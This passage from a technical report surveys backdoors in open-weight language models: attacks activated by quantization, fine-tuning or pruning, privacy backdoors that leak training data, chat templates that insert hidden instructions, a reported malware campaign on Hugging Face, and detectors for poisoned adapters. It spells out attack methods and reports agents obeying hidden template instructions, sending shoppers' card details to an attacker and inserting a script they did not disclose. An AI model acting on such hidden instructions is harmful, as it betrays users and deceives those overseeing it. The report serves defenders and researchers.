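| Noise of 0.001 | 11% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 59% |
| QVec | 6% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 66% |
| QuantGuard (adjusts the rounding of each weight) | 63% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69% |
| FlipGuard (changes the weights with large rounding errors) | 33% | −2.9 to −0.4 | – |
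| ReQOR, 32 directions | 12% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 7% |
| ReQOR, all directions | 11% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% |

QuantGuard is more useful than the worst results suggest, because it failed badly in only one case and kept the attack below 4% in all the others. The comparison may also be unfair to QVec, because Seo and colleagues used the same strength for every model, whereas QVec's inventors adjust it to limit the loss of accuracy. But neither point changes the result for planted large weights. Only ReQOR stopped that attack, since adjusting the rounding does little good if the attacker has already distorted the scale.

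ReQOR restores the behaviour that the attacker gave the full-precision model, so it can't help if that behaviour is also harmful. Its 50 harmless prompts might also fail to reveal a backdoor that needs a trigger, like those in the agent experiments. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested ReQOR against an attacker who keeps the differences small on ordinary prompts.

For GGUF files, the volunteer who makes them would normally have to apply the defence, but has no particular reason to suspect the model. Noise and QVec can make the volunteer's files worse than files made without a defence. ReQOR makes the quantized model more accurate, and the version with 32 directions needs only about 3% more memory, so volunteers might adopt it for quality alone. It would first have to work with k-quants, on which Seo and colleagues report no tests.

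## Models whose harm begins with the user's own fine-tuning

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can publish a language model that behaves well until somebody fine-tunes it on ordinary, harmless data. A clinic, for example, might download a small model, test it and find nothing wrong, then fine-tune it on its own medical questions, expecting it to learn only what is in them.

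The idea appeared earlier in image recognition. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Latent Backdoor, a 2019 attack that planted an unfinished backdoor that the victim's own training completed. The early versions required data similar to the victim's, which an attacker rarely has. Gloaguen's attacker doesn't know the user's data or settings.

### Training a model for what it will become

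At every step of training, the attacker makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it for 50 steps on Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers. This stands in for whatever the user will do later. The attacker checks how far the copy is from the planned behaviour, such as mentioning McDonald's, and adjusts the original model so that the next copy will come closer. The full training objective is

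$$
\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta, \theta_r) \;+\; \lambda_2\,L_{\text{harm}}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big) \;+\; \lambda_3\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta + \varepsilon)
$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights the attacker will publish, $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$ is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is a score that falls as the model gets better at the planned behaviour. The first term measures how much the published model's answers differ from those of a clean model $\theta_r$, and minimizing it keeps the harm hidden until fine-tuning. The last term adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the weights to help the attack work when a user's fine-tuning differs from the simulation. The $\lambda$ values weight the terms.

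Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights affects the result 50 steps later would take a great deal of computation, so Gloaguen and colleagues use a standard shortcut and assume that the change carries through unaltered. They work out which way the fine-tuned copy's weights should move, then move the original's weights the same way.

Many different sets of weights give almost the same answers. The attack seems to find one where a modest change to the weights in almost any direction ends the good behaviour. When the researchers added noise to a finished model instead of fine-tuning it, the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's rose from 0.6% at the lowest noise level to 99.1% at a higher one. Quantizing the model to four bits raised the share to 91.8%, though quantizing it to eight bits had no effect. A volunteer who made a four-bit copy would therefore activate the advertising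 before anyone had fine-tuned the model.

### What depends on the user

The researchers planted three behaviours, then fine-tuned each model for 2,000 steps on four public datasets. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared, with the figure for an untampered model in brackets.

| Behaviour | Model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After programming | After maths | After medical questions |
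|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions McDonald's | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3% (0%) | 0.1% (0.1%) | 11.3% (0%) | 27.5% (0%) | 48.3% (0%) |
| Mentions McDonald's | Phi-2 | 0.3% (0%) | 0.6% (0%) | 47.2% (0%) | 65.3% (0%) | 43.8% (0%) |
| Answers harmful requests | Llama 3.2 1B | 14.2% (13.9%) | 51.5% (10.6%) | 82.8% (32.6%) | 93.0% (19.8%) | 73.6% (8.8%) |
| Answers harmful requests | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% (4.4%) | 55.5% (11.0%) | 89.9% (42.7%) | 94.7% (24.2%) | 92.1% (22.5%) |
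| Refuses ordinary requests | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8% (2.8%) | 2.0% (4.0%) | 0.7% (0.4%) | 25.2% (3.1%) | – |
| Refuses ordinary requests | Phi-2 | 4.6% (2.6%) | 6.0% (5.6%) | 8.7% (0.5%) | 21.7% (6.3%) | – |

Refusals were the hardest to plant, since most datasets teach a model to answer. The advertising never appeared after fine-tuning on general instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between that data and the planted behaviour, but it may also be because the general dataset was a version of Alpaca, which the attacker had also used for the simulation. When the researchers tried simulating with each of the other datasets, the attack always did worst on users who had fine-tuned on that same dataset, so an attacker gains nothing from guessing the user's data correctly.

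The user's settings matter even more. In repeated runs of the advertising attack on the smallest model, the advertising rate after medical fine-tuning averaged 43.6% with settings close to the defaults of a popular Hugging Face tool. Doubling the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, reduced it to 0.6%. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth gave 4.8%, and switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA gave 8.8%. With LoRA and programming data, the rate was 0.2%. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as strongly robust to these choices, which seems too strong. Their argument that an attacker doesn't need every attempt to work is more convincing. Many users keep the default settings, and a model that advertises in 9% of its answers is still a problem for whoever deployed it.

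LoRA isn't a dependable protection either. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li and colleagues simulated fine-tuning in a similar way to attack an image classifier, which the victims then fine-tuned with LoRA. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards, on five datasets the attacker had not used. Unlike the advertising attack, it needed a trigger in the picture.

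The advertising version of Phi-2 scored 66.5% on ARC, a test of school science questions, down from 76.3% before tampering, so anyone who compared it with a clean Phi-2 could have noticed. An attacker can still give people a reason to download a tampered model by making it better at a particular task. Gloaguen and colleagues made a tampered Llama 3.2 3B that scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, against 42% for the untampered model. After medical fine-tuning, the tampered model mentioned McDonald's in 92.3% of its answers.

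Simulating 50 steps of fine-tuning for every real step takes a lot of computing power, and the researchers tested no models larger than three billion parameters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this among the attack's main limits. The three-billion-parameter models were at least as easy to attack as the smaller ones, so there is little reason to think size itself would protect a model.

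### Pruning as the activation condition

A deployer who never fine-tunes may still prune the model, setting its least important weights to zero. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) hid harmful behaviour that pruning activates. They targeted the three pruning methods in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. One of these, Wanda, scores each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights.

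The attacker can calculate these scores in advance. They first train the harmful behaviour into the half of the weights with the highest scores, then train the model to behave well again by changing only the 1% or 5% with the lowest scores. Suppose the first stage adds 3 points to the model's preference for a harmful answer, and the second makes a hundred low-scoring weights each subtract 0.04. The total is −1, so the model gives the harmless answer. Pruning removes those hundred weights, and the preference goes back to +3.

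The researchers tested the attack on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all more than twice the size of any model in the fine-tuning experiments. Before pruning, the tampered versions answered 2 to 9% of harmful requests, roughly the same as the originals. After Wanda removed half their weights, they answered 81 to 93%, compared with 4 to 22% for originals pruned the same way. The attacker prepared using only Wanda's scores, but the other two methods mostly removed the same weights. Results were less consistent with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. At the same level of pruning, the tampered Llama answered 36% of harmful requests and OLMo 89%.

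Egashira and colleagues largely undid the attack by restoring the weights that the attacker had used for the repair, which cut the rate to between 0 and 14%. But they identified those weights with scores from the model before it was tampered with, and most victims would have only the tampered model. With scores from the tampered model, the rate stayed as high as 75%.

### Stealing the deployer's training data

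Fine-tuning can also expose the deployer's data, which might include patients' questions or a company's internal documents. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how to alter a model so that it stores individual training examples in its weights. Their "data trap" is a single unit in the network, with output $h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$. The attacker sets $w$ and $b$ so that very few examples $x$ produce an output above zero. When one does, a training step changes the unit by

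$$
\Delta w = -\eta\, g\, x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\, g
$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ measures how much the model's error depends on $h$. Dividing $\Delta w$ by $\Delta b$ gives $x$, the private example.

Thousands of later training steps would normally overwrite the stored example. To prevent this, the attacker connects the unit to the rest of the network so that $g$ is usually large and positive. The first step then pushes the unit's output below zero for all later examples, so its weights stop changing and keep the example. Feng and Tramèr recovered some training questions almost word for word from a BERT model fine-tuned to classify questions. One was about how the date of Easter Sunday is determined.

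Traps that failed to close could ruin the model, so the researchers used few of them and reported only runs in which training succeeded. The attacker also needs the fine-tuned weights, which most companies keep private. Recovering examples just by querying the model worked only on much simpler networks. A second paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, has a more modest aim that suits ordinary language models. The attacker already has a record and finds out whether it was in the training data. Its presence there could itself be sensitive if the data came from a clinic.

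A year later, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, recovered training questions from chat models just by sending messages and reading the replies. The attacker first uses their own questions to train the model to respond to a special instruction by repeating a training question that starts with a given word. After a deployer fine-tunes the model on private data, the same instruction makes it repeat the deployer's questions.

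This works because some popular training software, by default, teaches the model to predict the user's messages as well as the replies. The model therefore memorises the questions, and the backdoor lets an outsider prompt the model for them. The researchers describe the attacker as the model's creator, but they started from published Qwen and Llama models, so someone who modifies a published model could do the same.

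In realistic conditions, where the attacker had to guess the opening words, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 training questions word for word. People start questions in similar ways, and the 50 most common openings in public datasets covered 88.5% of one of the private sets. When the attacker knew every opening word and how many questions began with it, the share recovered reached 94.9% with the largest model (32 billion parameters), but this took about a million replies. The realistic attack still collected 2,000 replies for each promising word, or up to 100,000 for 50 words, so a company that monitors its traffic might notice it.

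Zhang and colleagues conclude that no defence they tried was satisfactory. Fine-tuning for longer made the theft easier, and LoRA and eight-bit quantization made little difference. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model learns from any one example, stopped the theft but cut accuracy on a maths test from 14% to less than 5%. An appendix reports a much simpler remedy, in which the deployer trains the model only on the answers. The closest of ten attempts to extract a question then matched 14.3% of it on average, down from 63.5%. An untampered model trained in the usual way gave closer matches than that. The researchers don't report whether this remedy affected the model's quality, but it looks like a sensible precaution for anyone with sensitive questions.

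That precaution may not help if the model comes with its own code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes code that interferes with training so that the model memorises passwords, access keys and similar secrets. The attacker can later recover them by querying the model.

### Testing before and after

Testing a model before fine-tuning it is common advice and can catch models that are already faulty, but it would have missed the advertising model, which passed such tests before fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest first adding noise to the model or quantizing it to four bits, which takes little compute and can expose their attack. They tried this only on the advertising version of the smallest model, and it might not expose a different attack. A short trial fine-tuning run is closer to what the deployer will do,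 and the harm usually appeared within a few hundred steps.

After fine-tuning a model, the deployer needs to test more than the new skill. A clinic that checks only medical accuracy could miss that its model now answers requests for help with crimes. But a large rise in harmful answers doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. The untampered Llama 3.2 3B answered 4.4% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on harmless programming data and 42.7% after. The deployer therefore also needs to fine-tune the originator's release on the same data, to see how large a rise to expect without tampering.

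Even a careful test after fine-tuning can miss harm that also needs a trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues made a version meant to mention McDonald's only if the prompt contained the word "sudo". After fine-tuning, it mentioned McDonald's in 40 to 68% of answers to prompts with the word and at most 0.4% of answers to prompts without it. Before fine-tuning, the word had no effect, so a tester who tried it would have found nothing.

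A deployer also can't count on fine-tuning to remove an ordinary backdoor that was active from the start. Clean fine-tuning removed one from a speech model in *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026). But in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in agent models still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), another backdoor's success rate fell to about 40% after unrelated fine-tuning, while the model's accuracy on its new task was within 0.2 points of a clean model's.

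Behavioural tests are weakest against data theft, because the model behaves normally until the attacker asks for the data. Zhang and colleagues asked a backdoored model for its training questions in plain language. If the attacker's secret instruction was also in plain language, the model returned far more questions than a clean one, which would have alerted the deployer. When the secret instruction was a nonsense phrase, the plain request recovered 6.2% of the questions from the backdoored model and 4.6% from a clean one, while the nonsense phrase recovered 35.9% from the backdoored model.

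## Chat templates that carry hidden instructions

An attacker can add a backdoor to a model without training it by editing the chat template, the small program that prepares each conversation for the model. This leaves the weights as the originator released them. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the attack in July 2025. The five malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face in November 2026 used this method.

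### Text that nobody sees

Each time a customer asks a company's chatbot a question, the template combines it with the earlier messages and the company's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The chat window shows only the customer's messages and the model's replies, so the customer never sees a sentence added by a tampered template. A filter that checks the customer's question for attacks will also miss the added sentence, because it runs before the template does. A filter could check the finished text instead, but it would have to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the company's.

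Fogel and colleagues put their hidden instruction at the very top, ahead of the company's, because chat models learn to treat the system prompt as authoritative. Their rigged template $T'$ follows a simple rule:

$$
T'(m) =
\begin{cases}
\pi + T(m) & \text{if } m_u \text{ contains } \tau \\
T(m) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $m$ is the conversation, $m_u$ the user's latest message, $T$ the original template, $\tau$ the trigger, and $\pi$ the attacker's instruction, which goes before everything else.

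Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the clean template. Unlike many backdoors in the weights, this one therefore does not reduce the model's accuracy.

Someone who read the template could find the addition, but the researchers needed fewer than ten extra lines, and templates can run to hundreds. Elliott (2026) points out in *The Program You Never Read* that even people who scan a model's weights almost never look at its template.

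### Wrong answers and planted links

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions with known answers, using the clean template and the rigged one, with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". When the phrase was present, the rigged template added an instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers.

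Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the rigged template and the trigger phrase were used together. With only one of them, it moved by about two percentage points. The Qwen models still got a quarter of the triggered questions right, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama got almost none. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model was asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him. Its answer was correct with the clean template (the priesthood), but with the rigged template and the trigger phrase, its answer was that he was to become a medical doctor.

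In a second test, the trigger was the phrase "include references if relevant", and the template contained an instruction to add a web address chosen by the attacker. In triggered cases, the models included the address as a visible link 90% of the time, in a comment that a web page wouldn't display 81% of the time, and in encoded form 67% of the time. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% holds for the visible and hidden links but not the encoded ones. No model produced the address in any other condition.

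The researchers also tested three of the models in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four popular programs for running models. The success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected, because each program runs the template first and then gives the model the same text.

The attack worked better on models that follow instructions more closely. Fogel and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other, but a causal link seems likely because the attack consists of an instruction. If so, originators can't count on better models to solve the problem.

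Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same idea in *BadTemplate* to make models misclassify text. They edited the template that comes with a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, to include an instruction to give a fixed label whenever a certain word or sentence appeared. In the best cases this worked every time. They tested six open models and three closed ones, but the closed models matter less here because outsiders can't replace the templates on their owners' servers. When they asked a language model to pick out the rigged templates, it caught only a small fraction.

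### Agents with a rigged template

An agent can act on a hidden instruction immediately, whereas a wrong answer does no harm until somebody believes it. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two standard sets of tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, using the trigger "Please complete this task carefully". They ran 3,868 agent trials, including comparison runs without the trigger.

AgentDojo covers banking, travel and office work. With the trigger, the agents carried out the attacker's task in 61% of cases on Mistral-8B, 69% on GPT-OSS-20B and 19% on Qwen3-8B. Without it, the rate stayed below 1%. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before acting. In most of the failed attacks, its reasoning covered only the user's task or ran out of space before it was complete. The model did not refuse the hidden instruction. When the attack succeeded, the written reasoning explicitly prioritized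 the hidden instruction, so a deployer who kept and read it might have noticed the attack.

In Agent Security Bench, the attacker wants the agent to choose a malicious tool. Mistral-8B chose it in 83% of triggered cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 34%, but GPT-OSS-20B also chose it 17% of the time with a clean template and no trigger.

Both sets of tasks come with defences against prompt injection, but these are designed for hostile text in emails, web pages or tool descriptions, not in the chat template. Three of the four defences made little or no difference. The fourth cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

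Two demonstrations used real agent software. In the first, an agent built with the web-browsing program BrowserUse bought two items from a mock shop. The labels for card number and security code triggered the attack when they appeared, so the shopper didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the shopper's name, address and card details to the researchers' server before it filled in the form, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout.

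The second demonstration used the coding agent OpenHands. When a developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", the agent tidied up the code but also inserted a link to the attacker's script, which it didn't mention when explaining its changes. When somebody later opened the application, the script ran in their browser and stole their login details. That person might never have heard of the model, and the script would remain in the application even if the developer switched to a clean copy of the model.

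Each of these demonstrations had only a few trials. They are convincing mainly because the larger tests show the same behaviour and because the researchers did not modify the agent software.

### Early searches for rigged templates

Anyone can search for rigged templates on a large scale because the template sits in a small, readable part of the file. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson describes a search by the software company Splunk that used data from January 2026. After removing duplicates from about 156,000 GGUF files, Hodgkinson had roughly 50 templates worth reading. None looked malicious, and Hodgkinson called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited".

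*Canary*, an undated audit of about 185,000 models, reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty tried to run code on the host machine, which works only with software that still has the old flaw. The other four changed only the model's behaviour. One told the model to insert a link and not to mention the hidden instructions, though the repository had "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment. The audit describes its findings as risk indicators, which don't prove malice.

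The evidence of intent is much stronger for the five models that Düzgün reported on 27 November 2026 through a project called Malspark. The day before, Düzgün had scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scanner read only the beginning and end of each GGUF file to avoid downloading 2.56 petabytes of weights. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) adds that the scanner analysed 572,184 templates without running them, and that Düzgün then excluded research samples and security tests by hand. Two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, had published the remaining five models.

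### A program planted first and activated later

The Mir2k account appeared on 22 November. Over the next two days it published the two models that carried a Windows trojan at the end of the file. Their templates were clean at first.

On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every reply with a one-line command. If somebody ran the command in PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, it unpacked and started the trojan. ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker changed the templates twice that day. The first version looked for the model only in a fixed download folder, and the second searched all of the user's files, so the attacker was apparently still fixing mistakes.

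According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the trojan can steal passwords saved in several browsers, target cryptocurrency wallets, and record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam. It also mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. These details come from Düzgün's analysis of the program's code, not from a victim's infected machine.

This template was much cruder than the laboratory ones. It needed no trigger, so the same strange command would appear above answers on any subject. Many people would be suspicious, but people who run models at home often copy commands from the answers, and an agent might run the command without asking. The account had also created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The attacker apparently planned to have files ready under those names when interest was highest.

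### Instructions aimed at coding agents

The timdedid account published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and promoted them to people who work in security. If the latest message contained the words "What is", the model's chat template inserted a fake system directive telling an agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

This attack is close to what Fogel and colleagues had tested, with a trigger so common that most users would set it off within a few messages. It needed an agent that could run commands, so it did nothing to people who only chatted with the model. KIberblick points out that it also depended on the model obeying the directive. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it would have installed is unknown. The three copies had 482 downloads in total by 27 November.

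### What the platforms did

Reports seem to disagree about whether Hugging Face removed the models, mostly because they describe different dates. Düzgün wrote on 27 November that all five were still online. Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five for breaching its content policy, and KIberblick checked through Hugging Face's API on 29 November and found the same. ThreatRoundup repeated Düzgün's statement on 2 December, with its original date.

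The five models had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan and 2,428 a day later. Most of the increase came from the two Mir2k models. By 28 November the total was 2,807, according to Faisal. The number of infected computers is unknown.

A copy of the timdedid model lasted longer on Ollama, where KIberblick found it still available on 29 November, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it by comparing its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, with the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file. The hashes matched, which means the two files are, for practical purposes, identical.

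Disabling a repository also does not remove copies that people have downloaded. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the instruction that leads users to start it. KIberblick advises companies to search their servers and internal model stores for all of these files, stop using any they find, and keep them until someone decides whether they are needed as evidence. If the trojan may have run, the computer should be disconnected from the network, and its owner should change passwords from a clean machine.

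### What the scan could not detect

Düzgün's scanner checked only templates and surplus bytes, so it would have missed a backdoor in a GGUF file made from a merged model that had inherited it. It would also have missed a file that became harmful when a volunteer quantized it, provided the template was clean. The scan covered one platform on one day, so it would not have flagged an attacker who planned to change a template the following week, unless the file already contained surplus bytes.

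None of the reports on the 2026 campaigns confirms an attack on users through altered weights. Attackers may prefer templates because they can edit them in minutes without a graphics card. Attacks through the weights could also be going unnoticed. One person could scan more than half a million templates, but nobody can yet scan the weights of every public model for an unknown trigger.

### Replacing, comparing and rebuilding

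The simplest remedy is to ignore the template inside the file. Both llama.cpp and Ollama let a deployer supply a separate one, such as the one from the originator's repository. Using a separate template would have kept both attackers' instructions from reaching the model. The trojan would still have been in the Mir2k files, but the model would not have printed the command that starts it.

Replacing the template can make the model work worse if whoever modified the model retrained it with a different format. In that case, the deployer has to compare the two templates and judge the differences. Fogel and colleagues have released a tool for this and think it would expose even partly disguised additions. The comparison has to use the template in the downloaded file, because Pillar Security found that a repository page can display a clean template while the download contains a different one.

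Most differences between displayed and embedded templates will be harmless. Hodgkinson found that they usually came from style or from supporting different software. Some organisations also add safety instructions. In one of Fogel and colleagues' tests, a protective template combined with a safety-minded system prompt raised refusals of malicious requests by an average of 12.5%. An automatic alarm for every difference would therefore go off too often to be useful.

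Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning more specifically for templates that check the user's message for a particular phrase and then add to the system instructions. This would probably have caught the timdedid models, but a scanner that required a phrase check would have missed the Mir2k templates, which added their instruction every time. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker who expects a scanner can disguise the code. Such a scan is more useful for choosing which templates a person should read than for showing that the rest are safe.

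Comparing hashes protects against a template that changes after the first inspection. A deployer records the hash of the inspected file and refuses any later version until somebody has inspected that too. But a matching hash shows only that the file is the same as before. A company that had approved a Mir2k file on 25 November and recorded its hash would have blocked the rigged template but kept the trojan.

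To remove the trojan as well, the deployer has to rebuild the file. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks the template and the file's structure without running anything, then writes a new file without the hidden data. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which had been public for two days, and sensibly recommends reading its code first and running it in isolation. The rebuilt file contains the same weights, so any backdoor in them will remain.

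## Checking an adapter by its weights

Someone without access to the training data can inspect an adapter more easily than any other kind of modified model. The adapter's file contains every change it makes, and the base model, usually a well-known release, serves as a trusted reference. A merge mixes changes from several people, and rounding obscures the changes in a quantized file.

It is still hard to tell what the changes do, because nothing in the file marks a number as part of a backdoor. Researchers have therefore looked for overall measurements that differ between clean and poisoned adapters.

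### Measuring the changes

The correction $BA$ that an adapter adds to a weight matrix can be rewritten as a sum of simple terms:

$$
BA = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top
$$

Here $v_i$ is a term's input pattern and $u_i$ its output pattern, chosen so that the patterns of different terms don't overlap. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the term's strength. In a rank-4 adapter with singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, one term accounts for most of the change to the weights, whereas if all four values are 2.5, each term contributes equally.

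A backdoor that always gives the same reply is a simple rule, so it might show up as one unusually strong term. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea. It calculates five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer:

- the largest singular value;
- the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of all the squared entries);
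- the largest singular value's share of the total, which is 0.7 in the first example above and 0.25 in the second;
- the entropy, $-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is each singular value's share of the total. It is higher when the strength is evenly spread (0.94 in the first example and 1.39 in the second);
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the matrix are far larger than the rest.

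This gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The detector flags any adapter that scores above a threshold.

The researchers trained separate detectors for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to set up the detector, then tested it on 50 more of each. The detectors made no mistakes. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and between 1% and 5% of the training data was poisoned.

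In the more heavily poisoned Llama adapters, the planted reply could be read from the weights. The researchers translated the strongest output pattern of one matrix into a ranked list of words and looked for variants of "HACK". The highest-ranked variant came about fifth on average when 5% of the data was poisoned, but there was usually none in the top 20 when 1% was poisoned.

Lelle found a simpler sign of poisoning in how much the Frobenius norm varies across an adapter's matrices. Each adapter was for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and had 196 matrices, and Lelle adjusted each norm for the matrix's dimensions. The adjusted norms varied more in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, but the lowest variation among the poisoned adapters was only about 1% above the highest among the clean ones.

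The two studies disagree about what to look for. Overall size was among the weakest signs of a backdoor for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues but the best for Lelle, who found that most measures of concentration did little better than chance. Lelle goes too far in concluding that the idea of a dominant term is wrong, because entropy also measures concentration and separated Lelle's adapters fairly well. The studies also tested quite different backdoors, since one set produced a fixed reply and the other changed a classifier's label. The traces a backdoor leaves probably depend on how the attacker trained it, which is a problem for any detector that relies on one kind of trace.

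In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to tell clean adapters from poisoned ones using whole attention matrices instead of statistics chosen in advance. For Llama-2-7B, that means more than a billion numbers per adapter. They built a collection of 13,300 adapters, with triggers that included rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style of writing. The network was right 98 to 100% of the time when it was trained and tested on the same kind of attack.

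### Running the adapter

A deployer can also load the adapter and test its behavior. Lelle placed 21 different opening phrases before 60 known prompt injections and counted how often each adapter labelled them BENIGN. In a poisoned adapter, one phrase may produce far more BENIGN labels than the others, or the average across all phrases may be unusually high. Both signs separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones, even without the exact trigger, as long as the list included other RFC citations. With no RFC citations in the list, they identified 25 and 26 of the 30. The deployer needs test examples for the adapter's task and some idea of which mistake an attacker would want.

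Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, run the model on harmful and harmless requests and subtract its average internal activations for the harmless ones from those for the harmful ones. The result is called the refusal direction because it is closely tied to whether the model refuses. They compare this direction with and without the adapter.

On each of three models, five backdoored adapters shifted the refusal direction more than a clean adapter did. But the researchers plotted only one clean adapter per model and gave no error rates, so another clean adapter might shift it just as much. All five backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. A backdoor with a different purpose, such as recommending a brand of medicine, might not shift the refusal direction.

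LoRA-Patch also tries to repair the model's behaviour. It leaves the adapter file unchanged and adjusts the activations in the last few layers as the model answers, mainly by pushing them along the base model's refusal direction. Preparing the patch took about 15 seconds. With adapters trained on maths problems, it cut the average success rate of the backdoors from 74–78% to 39–50%, depending on the model, and maths accuracy fell by about two points. With adapters for common-sense questions, the backdoors still worked 42–71% of the time. This defence would not much hinder an attacker who can try again.

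Retraining can work better if the deployer has enough clean data. Sun and colleagues mixed one backdoored adapter's weights with those of the clean base model and trained the result on 5,000 clean film reviews. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 7.2%, close to the 4.6% they measured with no attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same reviews reduced it to 9.8%. Huo and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning with only 300 clean maths problems, which made almost no difference. The two studies also tested different backdoors, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference in results.

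The table summarises the main tests of each detection method.

| Method | Adapters | Backdoors | Errors | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values and related statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 600 for each of three models, 100 of them for testing | Two triggers | None | Clean and poisoned adapters for the same base model |
| PEFTGuard (Sun and colleagues) | 13,300 in total, usually 100 per test | Six text attacks and one image attack | 0–2% on familiar attacks | At least 100 clean and poisoned adapters for models of the same dimensions |
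| Variation in norms (Lelle) | 4 clean, 30 poisoned | One trigger | None | Clean adapters with the same base model and rank |
| Opening phrases (Lelle) | The same 34 | One trigger | None with related phrases; 4 or 5 of 30 missed without | Test examples for the task and phrases similar to the trigger |
| Refusal direction (Huo and colleagues) | 1 clean and 5 poisoned for each of three models | Five attacks that remove safeguards | Not reported | The base model, with harmful and harmless requests |

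### Unfamiliar attacks and models

In all four studies, the researchers trained the adapters themselves, so the backdoors used to set up each detector were much like the ones it was tested on. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested new adapters, but the backdoored ones had the same two triggers as before, and the clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used to set up the detector. Their perfect scores don't show whether the detector would catch a backdoor with a different trigger.

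Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one attack and tested it on another, in 12 combinations. In 11 of them, it was right 50 to 64% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. After they made some changes to the method and trained it on three attacks, it identified adapters with the fourth 90 to 95% of the time. Even when accuracy was poor, PEFTGuard often gave most poisoned adapters higher scores than most clean ones, so part of the problem was the threshold for labeling an adapter as poisoned. But a defender would need examples of the new attack to correct that threshold.

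PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, worked well on three close variants, but on a fourth variant, AdaLoRA, it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one. When the researchers trained it on AdaLoRA adapters instead, it classified them all correctly, even though the backdoors in the poisoned ones worked only 11% of the time. This suggests that it detects the effects of training on poisoned data, whether or not the backdoor works.

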